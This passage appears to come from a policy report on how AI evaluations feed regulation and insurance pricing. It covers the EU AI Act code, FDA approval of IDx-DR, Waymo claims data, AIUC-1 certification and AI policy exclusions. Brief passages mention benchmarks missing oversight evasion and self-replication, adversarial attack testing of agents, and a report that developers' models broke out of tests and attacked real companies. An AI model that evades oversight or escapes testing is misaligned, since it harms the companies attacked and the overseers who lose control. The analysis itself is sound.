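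Signatories also need qualified independent evaluators from outside the company, in addition to their own. They are exempt if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call, and found none. They are also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or meets the code's other conditions.

The second exception has a sensible purpose, since a slightly cheaper version of a tested model does not need a full new investigation. To use it, a company must have found no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

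A small benchmark is a weak test of whether two models are similar. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions and get about half right. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so a real increase of 10 points in accuracy would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. A company that wants to show that two models are similar should have to rule out a meaningful increase rather than merely fail to find one.

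### What common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can also miss the relevant ability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the European rules list as sources of systemic risk. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

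METR, UK AISI and the largest developers do test for these abilities, but they use specialized tasks, many of them unpublished, that the study did not set out to count. A language model sorted the questions, and it may have overlooked some that bear on these abilities indirectly. The result still shows that a provider can't meet the code's duties on loss of control by running the popular benchmarks and reporting the scores. It also affects the exception for similar models. Two models with identical scores on history and chemistry questions could differ greatly in their ability to copy themselves to another computer, and a company that relied on those scores would not detect the difference.

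The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The original Act gave the Commission power to fine providers of these models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories send their full model reports to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so an insurer may learn that an evaluation took place without seeing enough to judge it.

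### What each route does with weak evidence

Regulators can use evaluations for approval before sale, for declarations of performance, or to punish misleading claims. American authorities have punished such claims by Workado about its AI-text detector, by Pieces about its hallucination rates, and by IntelliVision, which promised "zero bias". These uses differ most when the evidence is poor.

| | Approval before sale | Declared performance | Penalties for misleading claims |
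|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The FDA and IDx-DR | The EU AI Act, where providers assess themselves | The FTC and Workado |
| Who judges the evidence first | The regulator | The provider | Often nobody, until an authority investigates |
| What happens if it is weak | The product stays off the market or gets a narrower use | The product may go on sale, and an authority may challenge it later | Nothing, unless the company claimed more than it could support |
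| Who bears the cost of waiting for better evidence | The company, and people the product would have helped | Mostly people affected by its errors | Mostly people affected by its errors |

The fraud tool's 90% sensitivity is based on detecting 18 of 20 known frauds. A regulator that can refuse approval could ask for a test on more known frauds, or permit the tool only as a reason to phone an applicant. Under the EU's rules, the company could declare 90% and start selling if it judged that figure appropriate. An advertising regulator would have little reason to intervene, because the tool did detect 18 of 20. If the company advertised the tool as "intelligent support for busy caseworkers", that regulator would have hardly any claim to check.

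Penalties for misleading claims can discourage testing, because a company that never measures its error rates has no embarrassing figures to hide and can avoid making promises. The penalties work best where buyers insist on a number, since the seller must then support one or lose the sale. They do not help the benefit applicants, who never see the advertisement.

Declared performance is better in that respect, because the company has to disclose it, but it mainly informs the deployer. The agency can read that the tool wrongly flags 9% of honest foreign nationals and decide to use it anyway, while a family whose rent is no longer being paid has no reason to have the instructions. Much therefore depends on how often authorities open the technical files, and on whether they employ people who would notice that a sensitivity of 90% was measured on only 20 cases.

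Requiring approval gives the most protection against weak evidence, but regulators can still approve a bad product or reject a good one. The IDx-DR trial was unusually explicit about both risks. Software with a true sensitivity of only 75% would have had about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. The researchers planned the trial so that software as good as they assumed would have at most a 15% chance of failing. A larger trial would lower that second risk, but it would cost more and take longer, and some patients would go unexamined in the meantime.

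Approval also requires a clearly defined product, so it suits a retinal camera program with three outputs better than a model that writes computer code, legal letters and medical advice. Approval seems justified for the fraud tool, at least when a flag stops payments automatically, because the task is narrow, the answers can be checked and the people at risk cannot choose another agency. If flags only prompt a phone call, declared error rates and occasional inspections may be enough.

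### Oversight after the decision

All these routes can go wrong after the first decision, when patients, cameras, software or fraudsters change. The Royal Statistical Society argued in 2026 for continuous statistical oversight of AI, and the FDA and the EU have moved partly in this direction. The EU's Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Article 9 requires providers to take account of what they learn from monitoring after sale. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes an FDA consultation on how to do such monitoring for AI devices.

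Cases that IDx-DR misses are hard to notice. Suppose a group of clinics uses the software on 10,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have the disease. At a sensitivity of 87%, the software would miss about 130 of them, who would be among the roughly 8,300 people it clears. If sensitivity fell to 77%, it would miss about 230. The share of people flagged would drop by only one percentage point, which an ordinary change in the mix of patients could also cause.

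To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinics would need to send about 850 randomly chosen people with clear results, roughly one in ten, for a full eye examination. A regulator could affordably require this across many clinics, with each contributing a few dozen patients. A single clinic has little reason to pay for examinations that will mostly find nothing, so it probably won't unless they are a condition of using the software.

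## What insurers ask of evaluations

An insurer that covers the benefit agency against lawsuits charges a premium today and promises to pay for the fraud tool's future mistakes. Its underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, have to turn the tool's error rates into an amount of money.

### From an error rate to a premium

Underwriters start from the expected loss, which is the average amount the insurer would pay in a year:

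Expected loss = loss frequency × loss severity

Frequency is the number of insured losses, and severity is the average cost of one. The insurer multiplies the two to estimate its average total loss, then adds its expenses and a charge for uncertainty. It adds the charge because a bad year can cost far more than the average and the estimate of the average may be wrong.

An evaluation provides only part of the information needed to estimate how often claims will occur. Suppose every flag stops a payment, one wrongful stop in 100 leads to a successful claim against the agency, and the average claim costs 60,000.

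| Quantity | Value | Where an underwriter would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (honest applications a year) | 98,000 | The agency's records |
| False positive rate | 5% | The evaluation |
| Share of wrongful stops that become claims | 1% | Past claims, if there are any |
| Average cost of a claim | 60,000 | Past settlements and court awards |

Together these give 49 claims a year and an expected loss of 2.94 million.

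In the national sample, the 95% interval for the false positive rate ran from about 4% to 6.5%, which puts the expected loss between 2.4 and 3.8 million. But an insurer with no past claims might know only that between 0.5% and 4% of wrongful stops become claims, which puts the expected loss between 1.5 and 11.8 million. Testing the tool on more applications would not reduce this larger uncertainty. The insurer would learn more by following a year's wrongful stops to see how many families sued.

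### Two portfolios with the same expected loss

An error rate for one customer also doesn't measure correlation, the tendency of losses to happen together. Suppose an insurer is comparing two portfolios of 1,000 companies, where each company has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs 1 million. In the first portfolio, every company uses a different model and the failures are independent. In the second, all the companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once.

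| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 million | 99.5 million |
| Loss in a one-in-200 year | 19 million | 1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | 9 million | 990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | 0.7 million | 79 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | 10,700 | 89,200 |

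The table assumes that the insurer holds enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in the European Union, and that investors want an 8% return on that capital. Under these assumptions, the companies with the shared model pay about eight times as much for the same expected loss.

Real portfolios fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two of n similar policies, then

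Standard deviation of the total = standard deviation of one policy × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, which is also the measure of how little the chatbot's question variants added to a test. With 1,000 policies, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 million to about 22 million.

Past losses are a poor guide to the shared model, because an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no losses from it in ten years. (The capital rule has a blind spot too. If the model had a 0.4% chance of failing, the one-in-200 year would contain no loss, and the rule would require no capital for a possible loss of 1 billion.)

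Evaluators can help insurers by recording which underlying model each product uses and running several products on the same cases. If two fraud tools each wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants and their errors are independent, both will flag about 0.25% of them. If both flag the same 4%, they share most of their weaknesses, and an insurer that covers both is less diversified than it thinks.

Failures can also multiply inside one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

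### What Waymo's claims record shows

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with a substantial claims record. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo, examined liability claims from 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the claims with the number that human drivers would have produced over the same distance.

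| | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The intervals here are based only on the counts and treat the human rates as exact. Even at the end least favorable to Waymo, its claims were less than a third of the expected number.

New cars with modern driver assistance are a tougher benchmark than the average car on the road. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, against this benchmark, autonomous vehicles had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those percentages imply about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims from human drivers.

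Few measures of frequency could be more relevant to a liability insurer than claims, because claims are what it pays for. But two injury claims are too few to estimate severity, the cost of a typical claim, and injured people sometimes claim years after a crash. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would probably have caused no deaths in 25.3 million miles either. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most expensive claims. It also covers only one company's software, and some of its authors worked for that company.

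The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, tested the same question another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They judged from the accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. They found that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the 736 incidents that remained after exclusions.

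Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. A crash count includes crashes that somebody else caused, for which Waymo's liability insurer would usually pay nothing. This probably helps explain why the reduction is smaller than in the Swiss Re study. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

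*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's cars had since driven a total of 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. That is about eight times the distance in the Swiss Re study, but human drivers would probably cause only two or three deaths even over that distance.

### Where the record stops

Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the 25.3 million miles were driven in those years. The company expanded onto freeways in 2025. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

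California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo had already faced restrictions and taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. In June it had recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. The cars still drive on California's city streets.

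The claims record covered city streets, so the ban does not contradict it. But according to Waymo, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they probably would not have appeared in a claims record of freeway driving either. An insurer that waited for claims would have learned about the problem only when a car hit a construction worker, so it would do better to ask for near misses as well. The three cars in one closure are also a small example of correlated errors, since cars running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same place.

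Actuaries have a standard method, credibility weighting, for pricing a risk with a short record. They combine the customer's own record with a benchmark:

Estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × benchmark rate, where Z = miles ÷ (miles + k)

The constant k is the number of miles at which the insurer gives Waymo's own record and the human rate equal weight. If k is 10 million, Waymo's 25.3 million miles on city streets give its own record a weight, Z, of 0.72. Its rate there was 0.36 property claims per million miles, against 3.08 for human drivers, so the estimate is about 1.1, or 63% below the human rate. With the same k, 1 million freeway miles without a claim would give a Z of only 0.09 and an estimate 9% below the human rate for freeways. An insurer might reasonably give some weight to the street record as well, but in November freeways caused trouble that the street record did not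 predict.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

Insurers have few claims involving AI agents, so the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) relies on tests instead. It wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and makes certification a condition of its insurance. It covers up to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

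Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describes the standard from the point of view of a certified customer, the voice AI company ElevenLabs. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. They cover the agent's behavior, such as whether it invents facts or uses a tool without authorization, and the company's preparations, such as logs and plans for handling failures.

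Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, and the company fixes them. AIUC then attacks the working system with thousands of simulated conversations based on real incidents. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. This schedule is better than most because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting that an update was important.

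ElevenLabs took out its policy in February 2026. Its AI agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which ElevenLabs says confirmed their robustness. The company's announcement does not give the number of failures. Limebear writes that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category, so an underwriter may know more than the public.

Even a perfect score would be hard to price, because the tests were deliberate attacks and the rule of three doesn't apply to them. Suppose an agent leaks customer data in 2% of simulated attacks and handles 10 million calls a year. An underwriter would expect 20 leaks a year if one call in 10,000 is such an attack, but only one every five years if one in a million is.

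The tests are more useful for choosing customers than for setting a price. They can show that basic protections work against known attacks, that one applicant is weaker than another that faced the same attacks, or that an agent has got worse since the last quarter. Underwriters would most like to know whether agents that score well also cause fewer claims, but AIUC-1 is too new to provide that evidence.

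An underwriter also needs to know which agent AIUC tested. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, and its customers decide what those agents do. An agent that answers questions about apartments has fewer ways to cause a loss than one that can issue refunds. Customers can certify their own agents, and those built on the platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met. This saves work, but a flaw in the platform could affect many insured companies at once.

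AIUC has a financial interest in the result. It writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and makes money when certified companies buy insurance. It would lose customers if it made the standard stricter. ElevenLabs helps write the requirements for voice agents, which it then has to meet. Paying claims would give AIUC a reason to be strict, but a weaker one if other companies carry most of the risk. They may do so, since AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist says that "leading insurers" offer the cover. An insurer asked to rely on the certificate should therefore find out what share of each loss AIUC would pay.

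### Cover that pays when performance falls

In some policies, the evaluation determines the payout as well as the price. CSIS describes one such policy, Munich Re's aiSure, which has been on sale since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if measured performance misses the target. Munich Re also insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Armilla AI sells cover for underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million. Its policies are backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, which underwrite through the Lloyd's of London market.

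A policy like this gives both sides a reason to argue about the measurement. Suppose the agency buys one that pays if the fraud tool's accuracy falls below 94%. If the tool began to miss half of all fraud instead of a tenth, its accuracy would fall only from 94.9% to 94.1%, and the policy would pay nothing. A separate target for each kind of error would be much better.

The choice of cases can matter just as much. If the share of applicants who use paper forms rose from a tenth to half, accuracy would fall from 95% to 87% although the tool had not changed. The agency and the insurer would then disagree about whether performance had fallen or only the cases had changed. The contract can settle this in advance by requiring results to be weighted to the original mix of cases, so that the policy covers only a decline in the tool. If the contract instead counts whatever cases arrive, the policy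 also covers changes in the applicants, and the insurer should charge more.

Chance can also trigger a payment. Suppose the policy pays when specificity in a quarterly sample of 1,000 honest applications is below 94%. A tool whose true specificity is still 95% has about a 7% chance of triggering a payment in any quarter and about a one-in-four chance of triggering at least one in a year. If its true specificity has dropped to 93%, it has about a 12% chance of passing in any quarter. A larger sample would make both errors less likely.

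Somebody also has to decide which applications were honest. The agency's investigators know the files, but the agency gets paid if they find more errors. The insurer has the opposite incentive, and a company that sells a tool and guarantees its performance would prefer to judge the results itself. It would be sensible for an outside expert to draw the sample at random, and for reviewers to decide each case without knowing the tool's decision. The policy should also leave part of the loss with the agency, which would otherwise have less reason to fix a failing tool.

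### Exclusions since January 2026

Most businesses have no special insurance policy for AI. Lyons explains that ordinary liability policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded these losses, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One of them, form CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

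The agency's chatbot clearly fits that definition, but the fraud tool might not. A court might have to decide whether a suspicion score is a "response", and whether harm arises out of AI if a caseworker read the tool's flag and then made the decision.

Some insurers have proposed broader wording. CSIS quotes a filing by W. R. Berkley that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

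It is less clear how much cover businesses have lost. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force in August. But a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and some insurers may never do so. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

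CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. About 80% of the combinations are marked "excluded". This is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss. Cyber policies, for example, aren't expected to cover physical injuries, whether or not AI is involved.

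Under the exclusions, a company that has carefully measured its chatbot's errors loses the same cover as one that has never tested anything, so it gets no benefit from that insurer for testing.

AI agents have made the wording of cyber policies harder to settle. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked real companies, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began to review their policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers are asking whether an AI system counts as an attacker under existing definitions, and who is liable for what it does. Many policies assume that a loss starts with a particular security event, such as an employee stealing data, but an agent might cause a loss using access that its owner gave it.

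The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In November the broker Lockton warned that transactions AI makes without human approval could change how insurers select and price risks (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). The insurer CFC, by contrast, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June.

### Insurers as private regulators

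Insurers can attach conditions to their cover, and some people hope that such conditions could make AI safer without new laws. This hope has good precedents. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of American fire safety law. Crash-test ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety have influenced car design for decades.

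Insurance also has the opposite effect, *moral hazard*, in which people take less care because somebody else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. This is most likely where companies would otherwise be too careless. For example, a company with assets of 100 million that might cause 10 billion in damage can lose only 1% of that amount. Trout sees less potential for insurance to reduce small risks or accidents that harm a company's own customers, because customers already punish a company for those.

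Trout finds strong potential among developers of the most advanced AI, but doubts that the market will realize it on its own. He proposes a law that requires the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by using only its own subsidiary. Trout works for AIUC, whose business could benefit from a law requiring AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

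Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and inconsistently enforced. CSIS argues that better information could produce a better result for AI, because those insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their data. Poor information may be part of the explanation, but an insurer that knows how risky a customer is may still drop its conditions to win the business from a competitor.

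Insurers lack this information for AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. CSIS also argues that AI losses have no stable average, because they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it combines different risks, which an insurer would price separately, as it does fire and theft. CSIS attributes such losses to one kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, but the Anthropic case was about how the company obtained books. Another of its examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals used fake video of executives.

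The problem of catastrophic losses is harder to dismiss. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to $300 million, far less than the claims against it. One fault in a widely used model could also affect thousands of companies, as in the portfolio with a shared model. CSIS says cyberattacks, by contrast, do not spread automatically between companies with the same software. But its report also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a single faulty update disabled computers around the world, and this weakens the contrast.

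Incentives may also fall on the wrong company. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from some protection against copyright and similar claims. If the agency paid 200,000 a year for a model and a fault in it led to 2.94 million in claims, the agency's insurer could recover at most 200,000 from the developer. The insurer can require the agency to check every flag, but it has little power over the developer, which could fix the model.

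Insurers also care only about the errors they pay for. If the agency raised the fraud tool's cutoff from 70 to 90, wrongful stops would fall from 4,900 to 490, and the expected loss from 2.94 million to 294,000. The tool would miss another 600 frauds a year, but nobody sues the agency for paying fraudulent claims. The higher cutoff might well be the right choice for this tool, but a liability insurer would favor it even if the additional missed frauds did more harm than the wrongful stops it prevented.

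The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. The new products from CFC and others support their view that cover will be available. But the cyber market suggests that this cover may not make anyone more careful.

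### The CSIS proposals

CSIS proposes four remedies, each for a different weakness in the market.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents at NIST | Missing loss data | Counts of incidents are not rates |
| A working group of state and federal officials on exclusions | Broad or unclear policy wording | Insurers made to state their position may exclude more |
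| A government backstop for catastrophic losses | Correlated losses too large for private insurers | Defining the event that triggers it |
| Licensed organizations that verify AI systems | Insurers cannot see how customers use AI | Who chooses and pays the verifier |

The database would accept anonymous voluntary reports, much as an American aviation program has collected pilots' reports of near misses since 1976. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS puts this proposal first because its other proposals would use the data, and the database would be cheap and useful for learning how systems fail. But it would not supply loss frequencies by itself, although CSIS suggests it would. If 200 agencies report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about evictions, an underwriter still doesn't know whether that happened in 200,000 conversations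 or 200 million, or how many other agencies had the same problem and didn't report it. The database would also need usage figures, which companies may be less willing to share.

The working group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. CSIS accepts that requiring a declaration would lead to some new exclusions, but a business that knows it isn't covered can look for other insurance. If its policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, it may learn whether it is covered only in court.

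The backstop would follow the American system for nuclear accidents. Private insurance would pay first, then a fund financed by the whole industry, and finally the government. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others suggests about $500 million for the private layer and a fund in the low tens of billions. Because the government would pay last, companies would still have a reason to prevent losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the plan now but put it in place later, when there are data to set the amounts. The law would also need to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in a $1.4 billion dispute over whether the attack counted as an act of war.

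The proposal to license verifiers would affect evaluations most directly. Connecticut has passed a law that allows up to five such organizations from July 2027. Companies could volunteer to have an AI system checked, and courts would give the result some weight as evidence. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and funded the CSIS report, so the report's recommendation is not independent support for it.

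Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public license, and that the state bills forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but the verifier would still depend on the developer for its next contract. Letting the insurer or the state choose the verifier would solve this more directly.

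A bill in Ohio would go further than Connecticut's law: a verified company would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked, unless there was strong evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. If this protected the benefit agency and cut successful claims from 49 a year to five, the expected loss would fall from 2.94 million to 300,000. The fraud tool would still wrongly stop 4,900 payments, and the insurance would be cheaper because 44 families a year would have to bear the cost of an eviction themselves.
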